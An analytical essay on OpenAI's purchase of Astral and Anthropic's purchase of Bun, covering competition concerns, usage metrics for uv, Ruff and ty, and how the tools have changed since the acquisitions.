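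OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number of Codex users at over 5 million on 2 June. That figure covered Codex alone, but after launching ChatGPT Work on 9 July, OpenAI counted the users of both products together. Latent Space justifies this by pointing out that ChatGPT Work runs on the Codex harness, so its users are Codex users too, "even if they aren't traditional engineers". In August, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, announced 20 million active Codex users. But internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for the company's coding and work agents together, so the 20 million are probably not all using Codex for programming.

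It also isn't clear who counts as an active user. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), written during the July surge, complained that OpenAI had not explained what a person had to do to be counted. It also said outsiders could not tell how many of the new users had only tried the feature inside ChatGPT.

Annualised revenue, or run-rate revenue, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the revenue received over a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May, or about $3.9 billion a month. Rijo (2026) reported that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of the year, an average of about $2.7 billion a month. Both figures can be right, because revenue was much lower in the early months.

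Those figures cover all of Anthropic, not just Claude Code. 虎嗅网 (2026), a Chinese business site that also carried the August article, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. On those figures, Claude Code would account for a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the rest came from selling access to its models, including to companies that make other coding tools, so Anthropic's lead in total revenue does not show that Claude Code was ahead of Codex.

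It's also impossible to estimate revenue from the number of users without knowing what they pay. A thousand people on a $20 monthly plan bring in as much as a hundred people on a $200 plan. People who don't program may also bring in less revenue for an AI company. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that customers who use Claude's business version for work other than coding pay an average of under $75 a month. If the same is true at OpenAI, a count that includes ChatGPT Work overstates the size of Codex's business. 虎嗅网 noted that there was no public data on how many Codex users had become high-paying business customers.

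TickerTrends found that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with the previous four weeks. It can't have been measuring the Codex user count that OpenAI announced, which roughly doubled over the same period. If it was estimating revenue, much of the summer's growth in Codex users came from people who paid little or nothing.

Even so, the figures roughly show that Claude Code was growing very fast when OpenAI bought Astral in March, and that Codex was growing faster by August. OpenAI therefore had good reason in March to spend money on catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to go public, that Anthropic's growth as a company also slowed in the third quarter but had probably picked up again in the fourth.

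Astral's tools are unlikely to have caused much of this. The July surge began when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, and moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day. OpenAI also temporarily lifted some usage limits. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users, Anthropic extended a discount on Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. The two companies were competing mainly on models, prices and limits, none of which uv affects.

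### Why Anthropic bought Bun

Bun does much of what uv does, but for JavaScript, the main language of the web, instead of Python. It also runs JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 because his browser game took 45 seconds to reload after each change. Like uv, it is fast, free and permissively licensed.

Claude Code began using Bun in July 2025, five months before Anthropic bought Bun, as Willison noted at the time. Bun can pack a JavaScript program and everything it needs into a single file that runs on a computer with no other JavaScript software installed. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to millions of people in this form, so, as Bun wrote in its own announcement, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks."

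Anthropic said it wanted Claude Code to be faster and more stable. Sumner's reasons for selling Bun resembled Marsh's. Bun had raised $26 million and had enough left to last more than four years, but it had no revenue, and he didn't want to put its users through the company's attempts to find a way to make money. He also talked to many of Anthropic's competitors, and he chose Anthropic because he thought it would win.

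Their promises were more definite than the ones OpenAI later made about Astral. Both companies said that Bun would remain open source under the MIT licence, whereas OpenAI did not mention uv's licence. Bun also promised that the same team would continue working on it in public, and that it would still aim to replace Node.js, the standard way to run JavaScript outside a browser. But Sumner wrote that, even before the acquisition, the team had been giving priority to problems reported by Claude Code's developers "for several months".

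### What has happened to Bun since

Bun is still open source. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of its code from the language Zig into Rust. He explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), that Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and that Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when they made mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One translated a file, and at least two others looked for faults in the result without seeing the translator's reasoning. The team merged the new version on 14 May, after 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

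Bun's Rust version passed all of the existing tests but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a check that programmers use to catch mistakes. The code inside this check always runs in Zig, but it ran only in test builds of the Rust version, so the finished program skipped a necessary step and automatic reloading failed for some web projects.

Marsh had worried about this sort of fault before Sumner published his account. On The Peterman Pod, Marsh said that a rewrite swaps known problems for unknown ones. Even a good test suite only approximates correct behaviour, so users have to find the bugs that the tests miss. He was glad that Bun's team was experimenting, but Astral had no plans to do the same. Millions of engineers rely on uv, he said, and his team still saw value in understanding its own code deeply.

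Anthropic benefited from the new Bun before most people did. Claude Code used it from 17 June, nine weeks before the first stable public release, version 1.4, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by searching his own copy of Claude Code and finding a Bun version number that had no stable release yet. The advantage was small, because Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and anyone could install a preview of the same version by early July. Claude Code's users were also the ones exposed to any remaining faults.

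Most of the improvements then reached everybody. Version 1.4 cut Claude Code's typical processor use from 5.8% to 2.5% and reduced ordinary web servers' memory use by 13% to 48%. A Russian news report, *Bun 1.4* (2026), confirms that the licence was still MIT. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes and a fast type checker for TypeScript. Later that month, the software company Trigger.dev began letting customers run their programs entirely on Bun 1.4.4, without Node.js, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026).

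Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written just before the August release, lists the dates that Sumner had announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Bun had gone three months without a stable release, its longest gap since 2022. Over 5,000 proposed changes were waiting, and in the previous month an automated account had made about 15,800 commits, compared with Sumner's 790. Piirainen had switched all his work to Bun and felt that the project had stopped being honest with its users. He complained about Bun's reliance on AI and its broken promises about dates, but he did not accuse Anthropic of withholding anything from competitors.

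### How Bun and Astral differ

Anthropic had a more urgent reason to buy Bun than OpenAI had to buy Astral. Claude Code runs on Bun, so a serious fault in Bun can stop it from starting. Codex's command-line version is written in Rust and can start without uv. It needs uv only when it works on a Python project that uses uv, as does Claude Code.

A fault in uv would stop both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and a faster uv would help both. The need to secure software that its product could not do without therefore explains Anthropic's purchase much better than OpenAI's. OpenAI used Astral's tools heavily internally, which gave it some of the same motive, but for its own engineers' work rather than for Codex.

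This difference also makes Anthropic more likely than OpenAI to be able to disrupt a rival directly. OpenCode, a competing coding agent, also runs on Bun, so Anthropic owns software inside a competitor's product. OpenAI owns a tool that its competitors' agents use for some of their customers' work. OpenCode could, however, keep using the existing version of Bun.

### The merger review

OpenAI did not name the regulator whose approval the Astral deal required. In the United States, companies that have to report a merger normally wait 30 days before completing it, and an in-depth investigation usually adds many months. Astral's team joined OpenAI about six weeks after the announcement, so any American review almost certainly ended without one. The agencies keep merger filings confidential and don't have to explain why they let a deal through, so a quick clearance leaves little public record.

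When a company buys a supplier that its rivals also use, reviewers usually ask whether the buyer could cut those rivals off or serve them worse, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer as a result. A deal raises this concern only if all three are true.

### What OpenAI could do with uv

OpenAI cannot withdraw the versions of uv that Astral has already published, but it controls what goes into new versions and could use that control in several ways.

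OpenAI could change uv's defaults, for example by ending every error message about conflicting packages with a suggestion to ask Codex for help. Claude Code users would then see an advertisement for a competitor each time an installation failed for this reason. Anthropic could have Claude Code remove the line, so the damage would be slight, but most people leave default settings alone and some would follow the suggestion.

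OpenAI could also benefit from early access to Astral's changes. If Astral redesigned ty's error messages, OpenAI could train its next model on them before anyone else had seen them, and Codex would handle them better on the day of release. Competitors would have to wait for their next round of training. But Astral develops its tools in public, so Anthropic can normally read and run a new feature before its official release. To keep a feature secret, Astral would have to develop it in private and break Marsh's promise to "keep building in the open". Anthropic's nine-week lead with the new Bun shows that an owner can get early access even when a project stays public, but that the benefit may be modest.

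Priorities are harder for outsiders to check. For example, the team might have time this week to fix only one of two faults, one that slows down OpenAI's own codebase and one that makes uv fail in the isolated environment where Claude Code runs commands. Choosing the first would be natural, and outsiders couldn't tell whether competition had influenced the choice. Marsh has already acknowledged that OpenAI's needs slightly affect the plans for ty. Anthropic could write the fix for Claude Code itself, but Astral's team would decide whether to accept it into uv.

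Owning uv does not show OpenAI which packages people install, because uv normally downloads them from PyPI, which OpenAI does not run. OpenAI could add code to uv that reports this, but the source is public and programmers would probably notice quickly. Running pyx, Astral's hosted registry, would have let OpenAI see which packages customers downloaded, but the decision to close it removed that possibility.

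So far, the clearest difference in how Astral has treated the two agents favours Anthropic, since only Claude Code seems to have an official Astral plugin. But the plugin predates the sale, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI will behave.

### Whether OpenAI would gain

A company that supplies a part to its rivals usually loses money if it cuts them off, which discourages it from doing so. uv is free, so OpenAI would lose no sales by making it worse for Claude Code. The possible gain is large by comparison, since 1% of Claude Code's revenue was worth about $150 million a year at the August estimate.

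But OpenAI would get that money only if a worse uv made people switch from Claude Code to Codex. They could more easily keep Claude Code and install their packages with pip or Poetry, or use a repaired copy of uv from Anthropic. In many projects, changing installers takes a team a few days at most, while changing agents can mean new contracts, instructions and habits. A team that left uv would also become less useful to OpenAI, which wanted the tools partly because so many programmers already used them.

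If OpenAI made uv work badly with Claude Code, programmers would probably find out, since they can read uv's code. They are also the people to whom OpenAI is trying to sell Codex, so it would be risking their goodwill for an uncertain number of new subscribers. OpenAI has much more to gain from making uv work especially well with Codex, through a small advantage that nobody could object to, such as having the tools and the next model ready on the same day.

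### Whether rivals would be harmed

In the worst case, OpenAI could release the next version of uv under a licence that barred competitors. Claude Code could still use the last free version, and PyPI would still supply the packages. Problems would develop gradually, as new Python versions and packaging standards appeared that the old uv did not support.

Lockfiles could cause trouble sooner. If OpenAI's new version of uv wrote them in a format that the old one could not read, a Claude Code user might download a colleague's project and be unable to install it. The licence allows Anthropic to copy uv's code, but millions of people could still upgrade to OpenAI's version. Anthropic would then have to support each new format in its own copy.

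Anthropic should easily be able to maintain its own copy of uv. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Bun's rewrite, which moved half a million lines of code to a new language in 11 days, shows how much work a few people can now do with agents. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer and company founder, thought the rewrite showed how little a project is now tied to its programming language (quoted in Willison, 2026).

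The 11-day figure is a little misleading, though. Bun's team had very thorough tests and the engineer who started the project, and it still needed another three months to produce a stable release. An outside company working on uv would have Astral's public tests but not the people who know why the code is written the way it is. It would also have to persuade others to trust its version, which agents can't do for it.

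A small company would have more difficulty maintaining its own copy of uv than Anthropic would. A coding-agent startup with ten engineers, for example, would lose a fifth of its engineering capacity if two of them had to do this work. It could instead use a copy maintained by Anthropic or a group of volunteers, if one existed. Harm to small rivals is therefore more plausible than harm to Anthropic, but it still depends on OpenAI closing a tool whose value comes largely from its wide use.

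OpenAI could also gain an advantage without making uv worse for other agents. If Marsh is right about designing the model, harness and tools together, Codex might become much better at Python while Claude Code worked as well as before. Anthropic would lose customers, but merger reviewers generally treat that kind of loss as ordinary competition, because the customers who switch get a better product.

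## How much Python development relies on Astral's tools

uv had more than 126 million downloads from PyPI in the month before the deal, as Willison noted on the day of the announcement. In the 30 days to about 21 October 2026 it had 142 million, according to pepy.tech, a website that tracks package downloads. The world has far fewer Python programmers than that, so most of the downloads must come from machines, or from people fetching the tool again.

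In March, Astral said uv, Ruff and ty together had "hundreds of millions of downloads per month". If that means at least 200 million, Ruff and ty accounted for at least about 70 million of those monthly downloads.

pip had 659 million downloads in 30 days in the spring of 2026, according to pepy.tech's *pip*. That is about five times as many as uv, but the comparison is less useful than it looks. Python normally comes with pip, so these downloads are mostly of newer copies, and someone who uses the copy they already have does not add to the count.

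### What a download count records

PyPI logs each download with the package's name and version and the installer that fetched it, according to *Python Ecosystem Tool and Build Backend Statistics* (2026), a page that tracks the use of Python tools. The log doesn't show how many people were involved.

Many teams have a service that runs their tests whenever someone changes the code, usually on a machine that starts out empty. Suppose a team of 10 people has 200 such runs a day. The number of uv downloads in a 30-day month depends almost entirely on how the team has set things up:

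| What happens | Downloads of uv from PyPI |
|---|---|
| Each test run fetches uv afresh | 6,000 |
| Coding agents double the number of test runs | 12,000 |
| The test service keeps a copy of uv | Close to none |
| All 10 people install uv with Astral's own installer | None |

At 6,000 downloads each, 21,000 such teams, with only 210,000 members in total, would account for all 126 million downloads. The case in the last row is also common. The instructions on uv's PyPI page list Astral's installer first, and that installer does not use PyPI. People can also get uv through mise, a program that installs programming tools. mise's figures total about 121,000 uv downloads in the 30 days to 8 March 2026, about a thousandth of the PyPI count.

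Frequent releases also raise download counts. A participant in *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion on Python's official forum, pointed out that Ruff gets disproportionately more downloads than Flake8, an older linter, because it releases new versions so often. Anyone who always wants the latest Ruff has to download each new version, while a Flake8 user can keep installing the same one from a cache. The same applies to uv, whose most popular version made up only 11% of its downloads in the quarter to October, whereas a single version of pip made up 54% of pip's in the quarter to May.

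Downloads of old versions can indicate automated use. uv 0.9.0 was at least eight months old by October but still had 16.3 million downloads that quarter, or about 180,000 a day. Most of those downloads probably came from scripts that specify version 0.9.0, since few people would choose such an old version by hand that often.

Nobody seems to know how much of PyPI's traffic is automated. In the forum discussion, an engineer who had given a talk with Marsh in 2024 remembered a figure of more than 80%. Another participant looked up the recording and found a slide showing 27% for a single day. The share also varies by package. Automated tests accounted for 10% to 30% of monthly downloads of Wagtail, a system for building websites, and 20% to 50% for FastAPI, a tool for building web services.

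These percentages depend on testing machines identifying themselves as such. pip and uv pass that information on to PyPI, but Poetry doesn't. A coding agent that installs packages in a fresh container may not identify itself either, so its downloads can look like a person's. As agents take on more work, downloads that seem to come from people will become a poorer guide to how many people use a tool.

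According to PyPI Stats, uv's busiest day in the 30 days to mid-July was Thursday 16 July, with 7.0 million downloads. Its quietest was Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, with 3.5 million. Much of the traffic, including automated downloads, evidently depends on people's working hours, but there were still half as many downloads on a day when most people were off work as on the busiest day.

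### Packages that arrive through uv

The share of all PyPI downloads that go through uv is a better measure, because it reflects what people do with the tool after they have installed it. A participant in the forum discussion posted the figures for one day in about May 2025:

| Installer | Downloads that day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| pip | 1,349 million | 72.8% |
| uv | 430 million | 23.2% |
| Poetry | 51 million | 2.8% |

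In one day, uv fetched more than three times as many files as there were downloads of uv itself in the month before the deal. Fifteen months after its release, uv was already far ahead of Poetry.

This measure has faults too. An installer with a good cache makes fewer downloads for the same amount of work, so the figures may understate uv's share. Much of pip's traffic also comes from software that nobody has updated for years. pip 20.2.2, released in 2020, still accounted for about 25 million downloads in a day. The people who set up those systems chose pip years ago and may not have compared it with uv since.

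uv caught on fastest in automated testing. By October 2025 it was responsible for 66% of the Wagtail downloads that pip and uv identified as automated, and pip for the other 34%, as Colas (2025), in *uv overtakes pip in CI*, reported. Outside automated tests, pip's downloads were flat and uv's were rising gradually. A test service is an easy place to start using uv, since one person can change its setup for the whole team and every run then finishes sooner.

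### What developers report

Surveys count people, so a busy test service can't distort their results. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, runs a survey every year with the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, and published its *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results* in 2025. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about uv in its own survey (2025). JetBrains' *Django Developers Survey 2026 Results* (2026) covers users of Django, a popular Python package for building websites. Only the Django survey took place after OpenAI bought Astral.

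| Survey | Responses | Question, in brief | uv | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, October–November 2024 | Over 30,000 | Which tools do you use to keep projects' environments separate? | 11% | venv 62%, Conda 19%, Poetry 18% |
| Python, October–November 2024 | Over 30,000 | Which tools do you use to manage dependencies? | 12% | pip 74%, Poetry 20%, Conda 18% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 21,329 | Which of these newer technologies do you want to use next year? | 11.3% | None in the same question |
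| Django, May–July 2026 | 3,468 | How do you manage Python environments for Django projects? | 43% | venv 63%, Docker 31%, Poetry 11% |

venv is the tool for virtual environments that comes with Python, and Conda is a package manager popular with scientists. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 43% who use uv and the 63% who use venv overlap.

uv went from behind Poetry in late 2024 to far ahead of it by mid-2026. The rise from 11% to 43% exaggerates the speed of the change, however, because the two surveys reached different people. A third of the Django respondents had at least 11 years of professional experience, compared with 17% in the Python survey. The Django survey also recruited people only through Django's official channels, whose followers may hear about new tools sooner than most.

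The Python survey may have undercounted scientists who use Conda, a large group that depends less on Astral. A reader of LWN (2025), a news site about open-source software, noticed how few respondents used Conda considering how many worked with data. The reader suspected that Conda users rarely visit PyPI and so hadn't seen the banner advertising the survey.

Stack Overflow also called uv the most admired technology in its category. Of the people who had used it regularly in the past year, 74% wanted to keep using it. In a separate question with different wording, the figure was 45% for pip and 35% for Poetry. People who try uv evidently like it, but the 74% doesn't measure how many have tried it.

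The Django survey shows Ruff's use more clearly than any download count. In it, 43% of respondents used Ruff, 25% Black and 17% Flake8. For type checking, 12% used ty, 32% mypy and 4% Meta's Pyrefly. These answers may not be fully reliable, because 29% named Ruff as a type checker, which it isn't. Some respondents may have confused it with ty or ticked every tool they recognised.

Respondents were also more likely to use Claude Code (35%) than Codex (10%). The published totals don't show how many in each group also used uv, but since 43% of all respondents did, OpenAI has probably acquired a tool that many of its competitor's customers depend on.

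### What project files show

A uv lockfile in a project's folder is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because someone had to adopt uv for that project. Hopper (2026) reports in *uv won developer hearts. Now it has to win READMEs* that Andrey Aleyan found uv lockfiles in about 10% of the 100,000 most popular Python projects on GitHub. Hopper contrasts this with the 74% in Stack Overflow's survey and calls the gap wider than any in recent memory for a programming tool.

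The gap exists partly because the 74% covers only people who already used uv. The 43% in the Django survey is a fairer comparison, but it is still much higher than 10%. *uv Exposure* (2026), from University of St Andrews Research Computing, helps explain the rest. It describes a programmer who tried to move an existing project from pip to uv, soon gave up because it wasn't worth the effort, and then used uv from the start on a new project. A survey would count this person as a uv user, but only one of the two projects has a uv lockfile. Popular projects on GitHub also tend to be old, and a team can use uv as a faster pip without creating a lockfile.

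Aleyan blames coding agents for the slow spread of uv. Their models learned from years of examples that install packages with pip, so they keep writing pip commands. Hopper agrees but thinks this is only one of three causes. OpenAI could increase the use of uv without changing the tool by training its models to choose it for new projects.

All three kinds of evidence suggest that uv is the main alternative to pip, well ahead of Poetry. They differ on how far uv has replaced pip, because new projects and automated tests switch quickly while most old projects don't switch.

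### Use since March 2026

There is no sign that people have left uv in large numbers because of OpenAI. Downloads in the 30 days to mid-July, at 120.8 million, were slightly lower than before the announcement, but that period included a public holiday and the start of the summer. They then rose sharply, and pepy.tech's figures for individual versions add up to about 480 million for the quarter to October, or 160 million a month. The 142 million in the last 30 days was therefore a drop from the previous two months. Because downloads vary this much, the 13% rise between March and October is weak evidence of growth, and more test runs by agents could account for all of it.

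The Django survey shows that uv was widely used after the team moved to OpenAI, but it has no earlier uv figure for comparison. The Python Software Foundation (2026) opened its Python survey in January, two months before the announcement, so that survey should provide a better baseline. Its results do not appear to be out yet, and only the following survey could show whether the sale changed anyone's habits.

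### Three kinds of reliance

A tool can have many users and still be easy to replace, as Ruff's formatter is. The owner of the rainfall chart could switch from `ruff format` to `black .` in an hour or less, most of it spent checking that the new layout looked right. A team that uses many of Ruff's linting rules would have more work, since it might need several older checkers to replace them. Willison wrote that Ruff and ty are popular but not "load-bearing" in the way that uv is.

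Building a project around uv makes it harder to switch tools later. *Use uv for Python dependency management*, a document from the open-source online course platform Open edX, says the platform's Python projects should use uv to write the lockfile, create the virtual environment and install the packages. Moving to another tool would mean changing the lockfiles, test scripts and instructions in many projects, and teaching contributors new commands.

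Open edX had been using pip-tools, but Jazzband, the volunteer organisation that maintains it, announced in March 2026 that it was closing down. That made a tool owned by a large company the more dependable choice for Open edX, at least for now.

Teams like this rely on uv largely because their files and habits suit it. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on Python's forum, a contributor to pip listed uv's main features and argued that other tools already had most of them or could add them fairly quickly. Another participant replied that the list left out the best feature, which is that uv doesn't need Python to run and so can install Python on a computer that has none.

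That feature depends on python-build-standalone, Astral's collection of prebuilt Pythons, which other tools also use, so one company's decisions affect people who never chose its products. If the builds stopped, the makers of those tools would have to compile and test Python for each operating system and processor type, or find someone else to do it. A participant in the forum discussion called this "a non-trivial amount of work".

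Python's core developers were trying to reduce this dependence before the sale. In October 2025, one of them began an effort to bring the builds into the main Python project, starting with the changes Astral makes to Python's code. Astral supported the idea, but its engineers had lately been too busy to contribute. Another participant hoped the acquisition would make the work more urgent, since it would be "a real problem" for a single company to own such an important set of downloads.

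None of the surveys measures this kind of reliance. Someone who installs Python through Hatch, for example, would truthfully say they don't use uv, even though their copy of Python came from Astral.

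## What has happened to the tools under OpenAI

Astral has kept releasing new versions of uv, Ruff and ty since its team joined OpenAI. ty reached its first stable release on 1 December 2026, as planned, and is now OpenAI's default type checker. But the team decided to close pyx, the private package registry that Astral's paying customers were using.

### The pace of uv releases

In early June, Marsh told Talk Python that he had recently looked at the data and that the rate of releases had "basically stayed the same" since before the acquisition. uv's version numbers allow a rough check. *chore(deps): update dependency astral-sh/uv to v0.10.7* (2025), an automatic update request opened in 2025 and later refreshed, includes release notes that date version 0.10.7 to 27 February 2026. Version 0.10.12 followed on 19 March, the day of the announcement, according to *pypi uv 0.10.12* (2026).

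| Period in 2026 | Versions | Days | New releases | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement, 27 February to 19 March | 0.10.7 to 0.10.12 | 20 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Announcement to about closing, 19 March to 4 May | 0.10.12 to 0.11.9 | 46 | At least 10 | At least 6.5 |
| After closing, 4 May to 15 July | 0.11.9 to 0.11.29 | 72 | 20 | 8.3 |
| After closing, 28 July to 4 September | 0.12.0 to 0.12.10 | 38 | 10 | 7.9 |

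The later dates come from *Changelog* (2026) for May; *Update dependency uv_build to >=0.11.29,<0.12.0* (2026) and Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) for July; and *Update CI images and actions* (2026) for September. The counts are correct only if Astral skipped no version numbers.

Marsh was right, and the pace held for at least three months after he spoke. The first period is short, so its rate is the least reliable. Astral released at least 13 versions, or six a month, in the nine weeks from 15 January to the announcement, despite the dip in February.

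That dip lasted about a week, and the website where Kennedy found it showed the total number of changes rising in almost a straight line over uv's life. Marsh blamed the dip on disruption and travel, and said the team was only getting back to normal in the week of the interview, after two weeks of planning. Users would hardly have noticed from the releases, as uv went from 0.11.9 to 0.11.16 between 4 and 21 May.

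### What the counts leave out

Releases vary in size, though each counts as one. The only change in uv 0.11.10, published on 5 May, was a fix to how uv handles requests for certain pre-release versions of Python. uv 0.12.0 collected four months of changes that could break existing set-ups.

A team could give up hard projects and publish small fixes instead without changing its release rate, because a hard project can take months and then appear as a single line in the release notes. In June, for example, Marsh was trying to make uv's cache store identical files only once, even when they belong to different versions of a package, which he called pretty hard to implement. If ten versions of a 100 MB package shared 90 MB of unchanged files, the cache would need 190 MB for them instead of 1,000 MB.

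Coding agents also make counts of code changes less informative. Marsh told Talk Python that he had not really typed code in an editor for months. Outside contributors use agents too, and an agent can produce a plausible change in a minute, while Astral's engineers need about an hour to read and understand it.

The release notes for uv give an idea of the workload, because GitHub numbers a project's issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests in one sequence. The highest number in the notes rose from 18,565 on 19 March to 21,455 on 4 September, or about 17 new items a day. Some of these come from Astral's own engineers, but if only six a day were outside changes that needed an hour each, they would fill most of one engineer's working day. The number of releases does not show how many of the other items got an answer.

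It would not reveal departures either, at least at first. Neither company appears to have published a list of who has left or joined the Astral team since May. In June, Marsh said the people who had worked on pyx were moving to other Astral projects. Marsh was still writing Astral's announcements in December.

The project most vulnerable to losing one person is python-build-standalone, which provides prebuilt copies of Python that other companies' tools also use. One engineer worked on it full time before the acquisition and, according to Marsh, still did in June. If OpenAI moved that engineer to Codex, uv's releases might continue as usual, but new versions of Python might arrive late for everyone who relies on the builds.

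There was no sign of such neglect in the first days. Version 0.11.9 of uv, released on 4 May, included a test version of the next Python 3.14 update. The update would restore Python's old method of clearing unused data from memory, because the new method in 3.14 had caused some programs to use far more memory than expected. Astral asked uv's users to try the test version before the official release.

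### New features in uv and Ruff

Marsh said in June that the team wanted to ship popular requests that had never fitted into its plans. It had already shipped at least one old request by then. *Update dependency astral-sh/uv to v0.11.16* (2025) shows that the 21 May release let projects use package archives stored in a Git repository. The GitHub item for this feature is number 10,072, so if people have been opening items at anything like the current rate, it was opened well over a year before the release.

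His own example was locked tool installs. If a developer tests a command-line program with particular versions of ten packages and publishes the lockfile, people who install the program with `uv tool install` may still get newer versions, in a combination the developer never tried. These users want uv to reuse the developer's lockfile. It is unclear whether Astral has shipped this.

uv also continued to receive speed and safety improvements, which users of a package installer need more than new features. The version of 30 June reused more of the solver's earlier work from one step to the next, according to *Update dependency uv_build to >=0.11.26,<0.12.0* (2026). The version of 1 September sped up the installation of packages not yet in the cache. It also addressed a possible memory fault in the component that reads only part of a wheel, which someone could have tried to exploit with a specially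 made package. *pypi uv 0.12.9* (2026) also lists fixes that stop uv from leaking passwords and other secrets in some circumstances.

uv 0.12.0 made a more visible change. `uv init`, the command that starts a new project, used to put a single program file in the main folder. Willison (2026), in *uv 0.12.0*, found that it now creates a package inside a folder called `src`, along with the settings needed to build and run it. He decided that it was time to adopt this layout himself, and wondered when Astral would consider uv ready for version 1.0.

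Ruff's largest change came on 23 July, when Westbrook (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, announced that Ruff would check code against 413 rules by default, up from 59. Astral had last revised the defaults in version 0.1.0, and the total number of rules had since grown from 708 to 968. Some of the newly enabled rules catch mistakes that stop a program immediately, such as a `yield` statement in the function that sets up a new object, which makes Python fail when the program tries to create that object.

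The wider selection of rules should help people and agents who run Ruff without configuring it. An update could also produce hundreds of errors in a project that previously had none, although its owner can restore the old rules with one setting. OpenAI's involvement does not obviously explain the change, since any linter maker might have done the same after adding so many rules.

In October, Astral began to connect its tools more closely. Python lets a short program list the packages it needs in a comment, so the rainfall chart could begin like this:

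```python
# /// script
# dependencies = ["matplotlib"]
# ///
```

uv could already read this comment and install Matplotlib before running the program. With the new feature, ty reads it too and has uv prepare the packages, so it can check how the program uses Matplotlib. Sklenka called this a step towards an integrated set of tools, but wrote that each should remain useful by itself and work with other people's software. The feature was still experimental in December.

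None of these additions works only with Codex. The most useful one for agents may be a small option, added in July, that makes `uv tree` output JSON, which programs can read easily. The `uv tree` command shows why each package is in a project. Claude Code can use the new option as easily as Codex can.

### ty on OpenAI's code

Some people at OpenAI were already using ty when Astral's team arrived, and Marsh's plan to make it the default there before the stable release appears to have worked. According to the 1 December announcement, *ty 1.0* (Marsh, 2026), ty is the default and most widely used type checker at OpenAI and covers many millions of lines of code. Switching to it made checks a median of 24 times faster and cut peak memory use by 73%. At those rates, a check that took four minutes and 20 GB of memory would take 10 seconds and 5.4 GB. An agent that runs the check 20 times during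 a job would wait a little over three minutes instead of 80.

Other companies are unlikely to see the same gain. In Astral's own tests on 18 public projects, ty was the fastest checker on 16, but on average it was only 1.46 times as fast as Meta's Pyrefly. Pyrefly was faster on PyTorch, which Meta also created. Much of OpenAI's improvement must therefore have come from switching from a much slower checker.

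ty also became more accurate. The French programming magazine Programmez! published some details in francoistonic (2026), in *ty 1.0 est disponible*. In tests of how well ty follows Python's typing rules, it now raises 14 false alarms, compared with hundreds in the beta version. It can also repair some problems itself, and it has built-in support for popular packages including Django and Pydantic.

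Another change reduces one of ty's earlier weaknesses. Consider a function that does not declare what it returns:

```python
def station():
    return "Leeds"

print(station() + 5)
```

Python cannot add 5 to a piece of text, so the program crashes. Early versions of ty treated the results of functions like `station` as unknown and did not report the error. ty 1.0 infers that `station` returns text and reports it. This brings ty closer to Pyrefly, which already inferred such results, and makes it more useful on older code with few declared types.

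The trial at OpenAI probably helped everyone who uses ty, because a checker that can handle millions of lines of varied code is likely to handle smaller projects too. But it also gave OpenAI influence over ty's priorities that other users don't have.

So far there is little sign that OpenAI's needs have displaced those of other users. Support for Django matters most to people who build websites with it, and their use of ty was already measurable by mid-year. The pressure to put OpenAI first could grow now that the company depends on ty every day. If a change would improve ty for most people but force OpenAI to correct thousands of files, Astral's engineers would hear complaints from their own colleagues.

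### The end of pyx

pyx came from a business plan that Marsh described in September 2024. He did not want the free tools to compete with a paid version, and planned to sell companies software that worked closely with the tools and replaced something they already paid for. His example, which Willison (2025), in *pyx*, quoted when the product appeared, was a private package registry.

A private registry hosts packages for one company, much as PyPI does for the public. A bank's programmers, for example, can use one to share a package for calculating interest with their colleagues without making it public. Astral announced the beta of pyx in August 2025 and named three early partners: Ramp, which makes finance software; Intercom, which makes customer-service software; and fal, which runs AI models for other companies. Willison thought the plan was sensible and consistent with Marsh's promise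 to protect the free tools.

Customers could also have their programmers download PyPI packages through pyx. Astral's *The next step in Python packaging* describes filters based on a package's popularity, age and known security flaws. A company could, for example, refuse any package less than a week old, to give other people time to discover whether it was malicious.

The most ambitious part concerned GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. A package such as FlashAttention, which speeds up language models, contains code compiled for a particular version of PyTorch and of CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs. Supporting three versions of PyTorch, three of CUDA and four of Python can require up to 36 variants. If the right one does not exist, the user has to compile it, which can be slow and often fails. pyx supplied ready-made variants and chose one to suit the customer's hardware. Marsh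 expected companies to pay for this because machine-learning researchers' time is so expensive.

Marsh told Talk Python that pyx had a few very good customers, many of whom had come to Astral because they already used its free tools. Astral had intended to build its business this way, but no longer needed to after OpenAI bought the company.

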